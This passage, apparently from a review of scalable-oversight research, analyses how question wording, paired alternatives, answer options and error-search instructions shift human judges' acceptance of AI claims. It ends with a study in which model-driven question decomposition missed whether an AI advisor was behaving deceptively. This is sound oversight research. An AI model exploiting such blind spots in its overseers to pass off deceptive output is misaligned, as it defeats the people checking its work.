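Suppose a judge has d′ = 1 and is biased only by a tendency to say "yes", which shifts the threshold by a quarter of a unit. When asked whether claims are true, this judge accepts 77 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. When asked whether claims contain an error, the judge accepts 60 per cent of true claims and 23 per cent of false ones. The second wording reduces false positives by almost half, but the judge is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Asking half of the judges each question would show how much of a measured bias comes from the wording.

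Having judges choose between two alternatives, as in a debate, cancels both acquiescence and truth bias. However, a suitable alternative can be hard to find. The claim that a baby's blood is too acidic can be paired with the claim that it is too alkaline, but an AI's summary of a long report has no natural opposite. If the experimenter writes an obviously weak alternative, the judge will choose the AI's claim whether or not it is true. If both claims are false, the judge must accept one of them unless the experimenter offers "neither" as an answer.

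The permitted answers matter too. Jain and colleagues' raters could call a sentence "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" or "doesn't require attribution", and the researchers counted every answer except "accurate" as a rejection. A rater who finds no evidence either way can choose "unsupported", but might have chosen "true" if the only options were "true" and "false". The longer list probably lowers both the false-positive rate and the hit rate.

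Asking judges to search for errors could make them better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, as well as moving their threshold, if it leads them to evidence they would otherwise have missed. A judge who has to look for the best argument against "too acidic" is more likely to think about the lost stomach acid. But a judge who feels obliged to find an error may also object to correct claims. Requiring the judge to name a specific error, and having someone check it, would discourage unfounded objections. The extra work might also discourage sound ones, since Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply a correction.

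Breaking a question into smaller ones can leave out what the judge was supposed to decide. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each problem into parts, send the parts it was unsure about to people, and combine the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 on fact-finding, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from roughly 20 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes mean little. Accuracy did not improve on the problems about deception. For those problems, the model wrote questions about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI giving that advice was behaving suspiciously.
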